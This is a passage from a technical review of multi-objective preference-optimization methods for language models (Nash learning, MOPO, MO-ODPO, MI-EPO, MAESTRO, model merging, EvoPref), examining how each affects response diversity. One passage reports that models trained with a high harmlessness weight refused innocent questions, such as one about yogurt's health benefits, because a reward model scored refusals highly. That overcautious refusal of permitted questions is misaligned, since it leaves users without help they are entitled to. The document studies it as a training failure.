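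MPO takes models that have each been trained on one signal and fits only the weights for combining them. This requires no further reinforcement learning, but all the models have to stay in memory. Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They measured win rates against the reference model on each aim and compared methods by their lowest win rate. At β = 0.1, the lowest was 46.3% for MPO and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. At β = 0.5, it was 53.1% for MPO and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With the weaker penalty, β = 0.1, MPO lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won.

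In that run, the weight on humour fell almost to zero because the model trained for harmlessness was already funny enough. A max-min objective uses a signal only while it is among the worst served, so adding signals doesn't necessarily increase the pressure towards variety.

### Nash learning: two policies compete for the raters' preference

MaxMin-RLHF replaces one reward with several, while Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without rewards altogether. They train a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then compete, each trying to write the response that this person would choose. The solution is

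π* = the policy that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when π writes y and π′ writes y′. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. No rival can beat π* more than half the time.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the only solution can be a mixture of responses. Suppose three equal groups of readers rank the responses A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, and policies that always answer B or C can be beaten in the same way. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time.

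A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent this circle. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score, and a slight change in the groups' sizes breaks the tie. Munos and colleagues work through a similar case with three types of people. When the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy produces the three responses with probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%, while a policy that maximises the fitted reward produces only one of them.

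Variety here depends on the group's preferences forming a circle, not just on readers disagreeing. The table gives the equilibrium without a KL penalty for several groups of readers.

| Readers' rankings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, one third each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The same rankings, held by 48%, 26% and 26% | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| A>C>B (51%), B>C>A (49%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
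| A>C>B (45%), B>C>A (45%), C>A>B (10%) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, 26% of readers rank B first, but the policy gives it only 4% of the time. The equilibrium makes the policy hard to beat, which is a different aim from proportional representation. In the third row, the policy always gives the favourite of a consistent 51% majority. This happens whenever there are only two groups of unequal size, because the larger group's favourite beats every other response. In the last row, the policy always gives the compromise because it beats both A and B by 55 to 45, even though only a tenth of readers rank it first.

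Nash learning has one advantage over the max-min objective. Both players choose their responses separately for each prompt, so the game splits into one game per prompt. If preferences among the responses to a prompt form a cycle, the policy has to vary its responses to that prompt and cannot compensate on other prompts.

### When the equilibrium is mixed

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved these observations in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They show that if no pairwise vote is tied and the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if one response beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner). If there is no such response, the policy must mix at least three responses, since with only two, one would beat the other. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that the mixing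 does not depend on a KL penalty.

The equilibrium can still settle on a single response when some of the responses beat each other in a circle. In one example, three responses form a circle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth. More generally, the equilibrium can use only responses in a top set, whose members each beat every response outside it, and it may leave out some of those members. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to games in which the payoff is a transformation of the vote share, and gives the condition under which the equilibrium stays inside the top set.

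With three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a circle, which leaves no winner. They also proved that a winner becomes very unlikely when there are many responses. With three raters, the probability of a winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. They conclude that Nash learning is more likely than RLHF to preserve minority preferences.

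That conclusion depends on the assumed model of the raters. Each rater builds a ranking by randomly drawing one response after another, with chances proportional to fixed weights that all raters share. The chance that a rater places y above y′ is then the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The preferences of the whole population therefore contain no circles, and the response with the largest weight beats every other. The circles appear because a few raters, taken as a group, cannot rank a huge number of responses consistently.

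A preference model that learned from many raters would average out most of this noise. Another theorem in the same paper shows that under Bradley–Terry preferences without ties, Nash learning and RLHF both collapse to the same response. Lasting variety would require cycles in the population's real preferences. Such cycles exist, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* and Liu and Long's team cite examples, but the theorem about random rankings does not show that they are common among a model's responses.

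### The KL penalty, the training algorithm and the measurements

In practice, Nash learning also uses a KL penalty, with a weight τ. The equilibrium is then unique and satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response from the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better options more often but not always.

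Suppose a share p of voters prefers the first of two responses, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The game then favors the first response by odds of exp((p − 0.5)/τ) to 1. With an 80–20 vote and τ = 0.1, the odds are 20 to 1, so the minority's response keeps about 5% of the probability. The pooled reward model turned the same vote into odds of a million to one at β = 0.1. The odds differ because a win probability can't exceed 1, while a Bradley–Terry score grows with the log odds of the vote, which have no upper limit. But at τ = 0.02 the game also gives odds of over three million to one, so a fair comparison of diversity has to match the strength of the penalties first, as with weighted sums.

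Training a policy against a copy of itself may not reach the equilibrium. A policy that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. Its answers would be varied when averaged over time, but at any one moment the model could give mostly one answer. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model, π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ), rescaled to sum to one, where η is the step size. They proved that the latest version of a policy stored as a table of probabilities converges to the equilibrium, so developers don't need to keep old versions.

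The team tested a neural-network version on summarizing Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, but the team warned that the methods relied on different learned models and that the test was not meant to prove one superior. Win rates also can't show whether Nash learning made the summaries more varied. In the three-way circle, for example, a policy that always answers A wins exactly half its comparisons with one that gives each response a third of the time.

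### Safety as a floor: MOPO

Variety has a drawback when one of the signals is safety. If signal 1 scores helpfulness and signal 2 scores harmlessness, a model that keeps the best response for each signal will sometimes give an answer that is helpful but dangerous. Drawing more samples helps on a mathematics problem, but here it would help a malicious user find the dangerous answer.

One reply is that safety should be a requirement, and that only the other signals should compete. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, developed a method, MOPO, that moves in this direction. It maximises one preference signal while keeping the others above set floors, which the abstract of the *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls "tunable safety thresholds". In symbols, it maximises

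(average of p(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to (average of q_k(y ≻ y′)) ≥ b_k for every other signal k.

The policy generates y, and a fixed comparison policy generates y′. The functions p and q_k give the probability that y beats y′ on the main signal and on signal k, respectively, and b_k is the floor for signal k.

The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((p(y) + λ₁q₁(y) + …)/τ), where p(y) and q_k(y) are average win rates against the comparison policy. Each multiplier λ_k is zero if the policy meets its floor without it, and otherwise rises until the policy does. As with MPO, the best policy is the optimum for a weighted sum, but here the floors determine the weights. Because win rates estimated from limited data may be too high, MOPO applies each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

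A floor on one signal can make the best policy a mixture of responses. In the running example without a penalty, suppose a developer maximises signal 1 and requires an average of at least 0.3 on signal 2. The best policy gives A half the time and C half the time, for averages of 0.8 and 0.3. Agnihotri and colleagues also found mixtures in a test with three responses, one of which was worse than another on both signals. The policy split its probability equally between the other two in one dataset, and about two to one in another. This is direct evidence of variety within a prompt, though the policy consisted of three adjustable numbers and was not a language model.

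The same mixture shows why MOPO's floor only partly answers the safety objection. If signal 2 is harmlessness, the policy gives A, which scores zero on harmlessness, half the time and still meets its floor. Even if the floor allowed only one unsafe response in a hundred, a hundred independent samples would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The floor is also relative. Because q_k only measures whether a response is safer than one from the comparison policy, a dangerous response can still count towards the floor if the other is more dangerous.

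The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further. At regular intervals it resets each floor to a fraction of the level a recent policy reached, so the floor can fall during training. It also replaces the reference model with a recent policy. If the rewards stay the same, n rounds of this are equivalent to dividing τ by n, which gradually removes the penalty's protection against mode collapse.

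In the doctoral dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) tested MOPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. When response length was limited, the mean length stayed within the limits in every case, as a constraint on averages should ensure. In a test with three aims, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM, a rival method, scored lower on the first two but higher on harmlessness, at 0.23. The dissertation reports these results for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the earlier preprint reports the same three MOPO scores for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear which model produced them.

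A stronger reply to the objection is that a developer can apply the safety rule to each response separately, reject those that fail, and let the remaining signals compete among those that pass. The model can then give both brief and exhaustive answers without giving unsafe ones, provided the rule reliably identifies them.

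## Preference-conditioned models: MO-ODPO and MI-EPO

The methods covered so far train a model for one fixed balance between the signals, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different model. A preference-conditioned model instead takes the preference vector as an input. The developer trains one model on many weightings, writing the weights into the prompt each time, and each user can then choose weights without further training.

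With x for the prompt and w for the preference vector, the best policy under a KL penalty is

π(y|x,w) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y))/β).

For any fixed w, this is the optimum of the ordinary weighted sum. An ideal conditioned model therefore behaves like a collection of MORLHF models that share one set of parameters. In the running example without a penalty, the best response is A for weights (1, 0), B for (0, 1), and C for equal weights. The model can give all three responses, but a user who keeps the same weights gets the same kind of answer every time.

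### MO-ODPO step by step

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, MO-ODPO. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded choices. In the online version, the model writes new pairs of responses during training and reward models choose between them. For each training prompt, MO-ODPO does the following:

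1. It draws a preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of weights that sum to one, and rounds the weights to one decimal place.
2. It puts the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. It samples two responses from the current model.
4. It scores both responses on every signal, using reward models that do not see the weights.
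5. It adds up each response's scores with the drawn weights and labels the response with the higher total as the winner.
6. It takes a DPO step on this pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two steps differently. In its version, each signal labels the pair separately, and training minimises the sum of the resulting DPO losses, each multiplied by its signal's weight.

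The two versions have different optima. At equal weights in the running example, C's total of 0.6 beats A's 0.5, so Gupta's version labels C the winner every time. Because the label never varies, the loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely, and the optimum is to answer only C, whatever the value of β. With separate labels, the signals disagree on every pair, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratios, as under RACO's weighted loss, and A, B and C each get a third of the probability. Separate labels preserve variety here only because they don't record how much better one response is than another, and so don't show that C is the best compromise. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, both versions give A more than 99% of the time.

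Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, on helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue and on quality and factual accuracy in summaries of Reddit posts. They plotted average scores at 11 weightings. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than every rival method except one, which trains a separate model on each signal by online DPO and averages the models' parameters. That method reached the highest score on each single signal but offered worse trade-offs between them. In one example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks. With 0.8 on harmlessness, it declined to help.

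The results depended heavily on the Dirichlet distribution's concentration parameter, α. All weightings are equally likely when α is 1, extreme weightings are more likely when it is below 1, and balanced ones are more likely when it is above 1. In the dialogue task, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In the summary task, a high α produced similar scores at every weighting. Gupta and colleagues describe both as forms of mode collapse and recommend choosing α separately for each task.

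### Overlapping responses and the split of total spread

Xie and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's scores also varied widely at any one weighting, and that the ranges of scores at different weightings overlapped heavily. Two users with opposite priorities could therefore get similar responses. The team argues that this happens because randomness in the model's sampling during training weakens the link between the weights and the response.

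Their method, MI-EPO, strengthens that link by making the response informative about the weights. It builds on an identity from information theory:

H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|W,X).

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the responses to a prompt when the weights are drawn at random, and measures total spread. H(Y|W,X) is the average entropy once the weights are fixed, and measures spread within one setting of the weights. Their difference, I(Y;W|X), is the mutual information between response and weights, and measures spread across settings.

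The table applies the identity to the running example, with the weightings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) equally likely.

| Policy | Total spread | Across settings | Within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, which ignores the weights | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Best conditioned policy at β = 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Best conditioned policy without a penalty | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The first and last policies have the same total spread, but the reference model can give every user all three answers, while the last policy gives each user only one. Xie and colleagues argue that increasing the mutual information encourages more diverse responses overall. The identity doesn't guarantee this, because mutual information can also rise when the responses at each weighting become more alike.

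To increase it, MI-EPO adds a term based on a guessing task. Given a response, one has to tell which of two preference vectors was in the prompt. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws two vectors, w⁺ and w⁻, and samples two responses under w⁺. It computes the weighted DPO losses with separate labels, then adds the average over the two responses of

−log σ(β_w · log(π(y|x,w⁺)/π_ref(y|x,w⁺)) − β_w · log(π(y|x,w⁻)/π_ref(y|x,w⁻))).

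This term is small when the response is much more likely under w⁺ than under w⁻, relative to the reference model. Training treats the part with w⁺ as a constant, to keep the model from overfitting to its own responses. The added term therefore only makes the response less likely under w⁻, and the DPO losses determine which responses become more likely.

The added term does not account for whether the two preference vectors should lead to different responses. In the running example, the model should write A under both (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). If it writes A under the first, the term makes A less likely under the second, while the DPO losses make it more likely. Xie and colleagues keep the term weak, with β_w at 0.01 and the corresponding DPO constant at 0.1. Setting β_w to zero gives their version of MO-ODPO.

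### Results of MI-EPO

The team tested safety alignment with Alpaca-7B, an older open model, on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base as a general assistant, first on the same two aims and then with humour added.

| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Reward dispersion within a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
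| Safety, Alpaca-7B | MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Assistant with two aims, Qwen3-8B | MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistant with two aims, Qwen3-8B | MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Assistant with three aims, Qwen3-8B | MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Assistant with three aims, Qwen3-8B | MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

On the safety task, MI-EPO spread scores farther apart across weightings than MO-ODPO did, and it cut reward dispersion within a weighting by more than half. The plotted scores for different weightings overlapped under MO-ODPO and were clearly more separate under MI-EPO. Hypervolume alone would not prove the wider spread, because it also rises when a model scores better at every weighting. Both changes were much smaller for Qwen3-8B with two aims. With three aims, hypervolume nearly doubled, but dispersion fell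 only slightly, and the lowest dispersion (0.36) came from rewarded soups, a baseline that averages the parameters of separately trained models.

Xie and colleagues count lower dispersion as an improvement because it makes the model more predictable. This suits a user who wants a safe answer every time, but someone who asks for five drafts of a speech may want them to differ, and nothing in MI-EPO's objective encourages such variety.

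The dispersion measure overstates how much variety was lost. It is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the reward vectors, so with two signals it multiplies two variances. If both signals' standard deviations shrank equally and their correlation stayed the same, a fall from 0.62 to 0.29 would mean each standard deviation fell by only about 17%. The measure also pools responses to all test prompts, so some of the dispersion comes from differences between prompts. A model that gave only one answer per prompt, repeated every time, could still have a high value. The results therefore do not show how much responses to the same prompt varied before or after the change.

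### MAESTRO: adversarially chosen weights

MO-ODPO's sensitivity to the Dirichlet distribution led Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, to let an algorithm choose the distribution during training. Their method, MAESTRO, is a game between the policy and an adversary. The policy tries to maximise

the average of w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y), with w drawn from Dir(α₁, α₂),

while the adversary changes α₁ and α₂ to make this average as low as possible. The weights enter the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a description of each aim. Each round has three steps:

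1. The algorithm draws weightings from the current distribution, samples a response for each, and scores the responses. It converts the scores to smoothed ranks so that a signal with larger numbers does not dominate.
2. It estimates how the average would change if each α_i rose, calls the estimate g_i, and replaces α_i by α_i · exp(−η · g_i), where η is a step size. This shifts training towards weightings with low scores.
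3. It draws new weightings from the updated distribution and trains the policy on the weighted rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adversary picks the weights that give the lowest weighted score, but the model may have more room to improve at other weights. In the running example, a perfect model scores 1 at weights of (1, 0) but only 0.6 at equal weights, because no response scores higher there. An adversary using these raw scores would keep picking balanced weights even after the model had learned to answer C.

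The team compared MAESTRO with five other methods on LLaMA-2-7B and averaged the main results over five training runs. On BeaverTails, its hypervolume was 10.59 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.48 for the next-best method, and 8.87 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.98. Its lowest weighted score across the weightings was also higher, at 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method. On summaries, MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume was smaller than the variation between runs. Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of 11 weightings.

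None of the three fixed distributions tested on HH-RLHF worked well for both pairs of aims. The one that favoured balanced weightings was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where changing the weights barely affected the scores. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

Some evidence suggests that the responses became more distinct across settings. When asked which animals one could hunt for fun, the model listed species with all the weight on helpfulness, gave a similar list with advice about licences and local laws at equal weights, and refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness. Before this training, the same instructions hardly changed the model's scores. A model trained on one pair of aims and then prompted with another covered a range of scores four to five times as wide.

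Distinct responses were not always better. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model scored such refusals highly. A second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave the same refusals lower scores.

The signals also need to conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on which of two dialogue responses was better only 26% of the time. One pair of reward models for summaries agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from unrelated signals. With that pair, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly.

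Lee and colleagues also tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B. After several passes through the data, the model's average scores were still almost the same under every weighting. They suggest that MO-ODPO needs a starting model that already responds to instructions about the weighting. If both sampled responses are of the same kind, the same one may win under every weighting, so the model learns nothing about the weights from the labels. They therefore attribute the failure to their set-up rather than the method.

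MAESTRO was evaluated by its average scores and Pareto fronts, which don't measure how much responses vary at a given weighting. In theory, an adversary changes which weightings get the most training, but not which response is best for each one. A single model that served every weighting perfectly would be optimal under any distribution of weightings, whether adversarial or fixed.

### When the model responds weakly to its weights

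Putting preference weights in the prompt does not ensure that they change the responses much. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), the average helpfulness score of a prompt-conditioned Qwen3.5-9B varied by only 0.30 across 11 weightings, and its average harmlessness score by 0.38.

Their alternative, LambdaMix, trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each signal and adds the adapters to the frozen model in proportion to the user's weights. The same weights determine how much each reward counts in training. LambdaMix's averages varied by 1.93 and 1.98 when it used the same number of training responses as the prompt-conditioned model.

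Both uses of the weights were needed to produce the full range of average helpfulness. The range fell to 0.12 when the researchers varied the adapter mixture but kept the reward weights equal, and to 0.14 when they varied only the reward weights. They scored one response per test prompt at each weighting, so these figures measure only the spread between weightings.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured that spread more directly, as the average distance between the mean reward vectors at different weightings. Its prompt-conditioned model, MOC, averaged 1.52 over two pairs of aims, compared with 1.08 for separately trained MORLHF models.

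MOC also penalises the distance between the model's average reward vector and the preference vector. This penalty could lead the model to vary its responses at a single weighting. In the running example, an equal mix of A and B averages exactly the target of (0.5, 0.5), while C overshoots it at (0.6, 0.6). If the penalty allowed no tolerance and had more than five times the weight of the reward, the best policy would include some A and B. But as with MaxMin-RLHF, the average is taken over all prompts, so the model could also meet the target without varying its responses to any one prompt. He and colleagues did not measure variety within a prompt.

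Training on many weightings may also help a model keep abilities that training on one signal removes. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly gave that side's answer by default and became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. A conditioned model is trained on both sides throughout, which might prevent the loss, though the experiments did not test this.

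When a model's responses vary with the preference weights, a developer can also vary its responses to a single prompt by drawing the weights at random for each request. If every weighting is equally likely, an ideal conditioned model without a penalty would answer A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The weights must be part of the model's input, because random weights that are hidden from it have the same effect as their average. However, a reader who always wants a brief answer would get an exhaustive one 40% of the time.

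Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct way to control these shares. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one cultural dimension and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target. The theoretical optimum changes only the shares of the perspectives and leaves the distribution within each one the same as under ordinary RLHF. So even if several good brief answers exist, the model may still give the same one whenever it answers briefly.

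## Families of models: Personalized Soups and EvoPref

A preference-conditioned model has to learn every balance between the signals with one set of parameters, and it may respond only weakly to the weights in its prompt. A developer can instead keep several models, each tuned to a different preference. In the running example, one model would answer A and another B, so training preserves both favourites even if C is a good compromise. The response a user sees then depends on how the developer combines the models or chooses between them.

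### Rewarded soups: one training run per signal

MORLHF needs a new training run for every weighting. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, needed only one run per signal. They started every run from the same fine-tuned model, trained each copy on a different reward, and then averaged the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N,

where the weights λ form a preference vector. A user can pick the weights after training, and the result is one ordinary model that costs no more to run than any of the originals.

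The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. For every signal k, the averaged model should score at least as well as the weighted average of the specialists' scores:

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N).

This is a pattern seen in experiments, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues expect it to hold when all the runs start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it.

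They tested it on LLaMA-7B with several tasks, including summarization, where one reward model focused on completeness and another on factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two models trained on a single reward each. The team also compared the soups, which took two training runs, with models trained separately on many weightings. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The soups did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

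### Averaging can bring back the compromise

Rame and colleagues also found that the soups' front passed through the scores of a model trained on the equally weighted sum. This helps efficiency but not variety, because the weighted sum favours C.

The running example shows why this can happen. Suppose a policy consists of three adjustable numbers, one per response, which it exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Averaging the numbers of two such policies gives each response a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. MPO uses the same product of policies, which equals the optimum of the weighted sum. The table compares the averaged policy with picking one of the two specialists at random for each request.

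| Policy | A | B | C | Reward-space diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 specialist, β = 0.1 | 98.2% | 0.004% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| Random specialist, β = 0.1 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Averaged parameters, β = 0.1 | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 0.67 |
| Random specialist, β = 0.01 | 50% | 50% | almost 0% | 1.00 |
| Averaged parameters, β = 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 99.99% | below 0.001 |

At β = 0.01, neither specialist is likely to answer C, but their average almost always does. As with MPO, this happens because each specialist gives the other's most likely answer a lower probability than it gives C.

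Real networks are not linear in their parameters, so the match is only approximate. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proves that, for some networks and rewards, averaged parameters miss the best trade-offs even with the usual KL penalty. Rame and colleagues show that averaging parameters resembles averaging the models' predictions when the models are close together. In the example, averaging the predictions would keep A and B at 49% each, but the specialists are too far apart for averaging their parameters to have a similar effect.

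In one of Rame's image tasks, averaging undid the specialisation. The team trained three models to locate objects in a picture from a description, one each for small, medium and large objects. The equal average of the three performed about as well as the model they were trained from.

Merging can also raise variety if one of the merged models gives varied responses. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, combined the lower layers of a preference-trained model with the upper layers of its base model, without averaging their weights. They drew ten responses to each of 500 inputs on four tasks, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. At almost every split point, the merged model's responses to the same input differed more in meaning than the preference-trained model's did. On translation and summaries, the merged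 models usually offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the sampling temperature did. The team did not measure the quality of the stories and dialogues, where variety matters most. Even so, this method lets developers restore some variety without further training or competing signals.

### Personalized Soups: six opposed preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied parameter averaging to preferences that directly conflict. They wrote six instructions in three opposed pairs:

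| Aspect | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for an elementary school pupil | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

The team then proceeded as follows:

1. A 30-billion-parameter Tulu model wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, with one of the preferences included in the prompt.
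2. GPT-4, standing in for human raters, chose the response in each pair that better fitted that preference.
3. A reward model learned from these choices and from comparisons with a neutral and a negative response.
4. Reinforcement learning trained a separate version of the smaller Tulu-7B for each preference. To save memory, it changed only a low-rank adapter (LoRA).
5. When a user asked for a combination of preferences, the system averaged the parameters of the matching models.

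The conflict here comes from the instructions, not from disagreement among people, so the experiment does not show that real raters would fall into such clear groups.

Each user picks one preference from every pair, which gives eight combinations. The system therefore averages only models whose preferences a single response can satisfy together, such as being simple, brief and friendly, and never averages the concise model with the very informative one. In the running example, a reader would choose the model that answers A or the one that answers B, and C would have no advantage.

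GPT-4 and 24 paid workers compared the methods' responses on each aspect. The response that was better on more aspects won. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, leaving out ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| One model fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 53.0% | 52.2% |
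| Original model with the preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original model without the preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |

The soups ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but people preferred the single model trained on all combinations. The soups were easier to extend. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the soups needed only two more models, while the single model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then chose the soups in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. But when asked only which response was more helpful in general, it favoured ordinary RLHF.

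To show how the 16 combinations differ, Jang and colleagues printed one answer from each to the question of whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The answers range from two sentences to a long paragraph on banana diseases, and some are friendly while others are sarcastic. Fourteen of the 16 call the banana a fruit. The answers differ mostly in tone and detail, as one would expect from the preferences, but some of the differences are errors, such as one answer that says the banana is neither a fruit nor a herb. Jang and colleagues did not measure how much a model varies its responses to the same user.

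### Merging repeatedly during training

Specialists trained separately may drift too far apart to merge well. To prevent this, *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) proposes merging them repeatedly during training. Its method, IterativeRS, trains one copy of the model per reward for m steps, averages the copies, and restarts every copy from the average. If m = 1, this amounts to training on the summed reward, because averaging single gradient steps equals taking one step along the average gradient. If m equals the total number of steps, the copies merge only at the end, as in rewarded soups.

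IterativeRS had an average quality score of 0.485 on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 0.473 for rewarded soups and 0.453 for the summed reward. This test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three reward models. IterativeRS also had the highest average reward in tests on designing molecules and DNA sequences.

Ghari and colleagues remark that multi-objective training can reduce the diversity of outputs if it focuses on a single mode (one of several peaks) of the reward. They did not measure whether their method avoids this. Besides rewards, they measured how evenly a response scores on the different objectives, calculated as the mean of its rewards divided by their standard deviation. In the running example, A and B would each score 1, while C's score would be infinite because its two rewards are equal. A high value therefore indicates compromise responses rather than variety.

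Their convergence theorem supports the same conclusion. It assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which language models do not have. Under that assumption, and with m fixed, the gap between IterativeRS and the optimum of the summed loss shrinks towards zero as training continues. The specialists are a temporary means of reaching a single model with a low summed loss. *Merge and Guide* (2025) instead argues that when objectives conflict, a widely spread set of trade-offs is preferable to one merged model.

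### EvoPref: evolving a population of adapters

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, keep such a set and build it by evolutionary search. They freeze Mistral-7B-Instruct and start with 32 LoRA adapters containing small random values. Each of 50 generations has four steps:

1. Every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores the answers for helpfulness, and a safety classifier scores them for harmlessness. The honesty score is the adapter's accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA.
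2. The algorithm files the adapters in an archive, a grid with ten intervals for each of the three scores and so 1,000 cells. Each cell holds one adapter, and a newcomer takes its place only by dominating it, which means scoring at least as well on every objective and better on one.
3. NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective algorithm, ranks the population in layers. The top layer contains the adapters that no other adapter dominates. Within a layer, the algorithm favours adapters whose scores are far from those of their neighbours, a rule known as crowding distance.
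4. The algorithm picks parents by pairwise contests and adds random noise to their parameters. In 30% of cases it also blends in an adapter from the archive.

The crowding rule reverses the preference for compromise. Suppose three adapters always answer A, B and C. None dominates another, so all three are in the top layer. Adapters at either end of the range of scores have infinite crowding distance. For any other adapter, we take the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divide it by the full range on that objective, and add up the results. A and B therefore get infinite distance and C gets 2, so the rule ranks A and B ahead of C, whereas an equally weighted sum would rank C first.

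But EvoPref selects adapters by their average scores, so an adapter that always answers C beats one that mixes A and B evenly, as happens with other methods that compare averages. EvoPref can therefore remove variety within each adapter's responses, even though it preserves differences between adapters.

### Results and the role of the crowding rule

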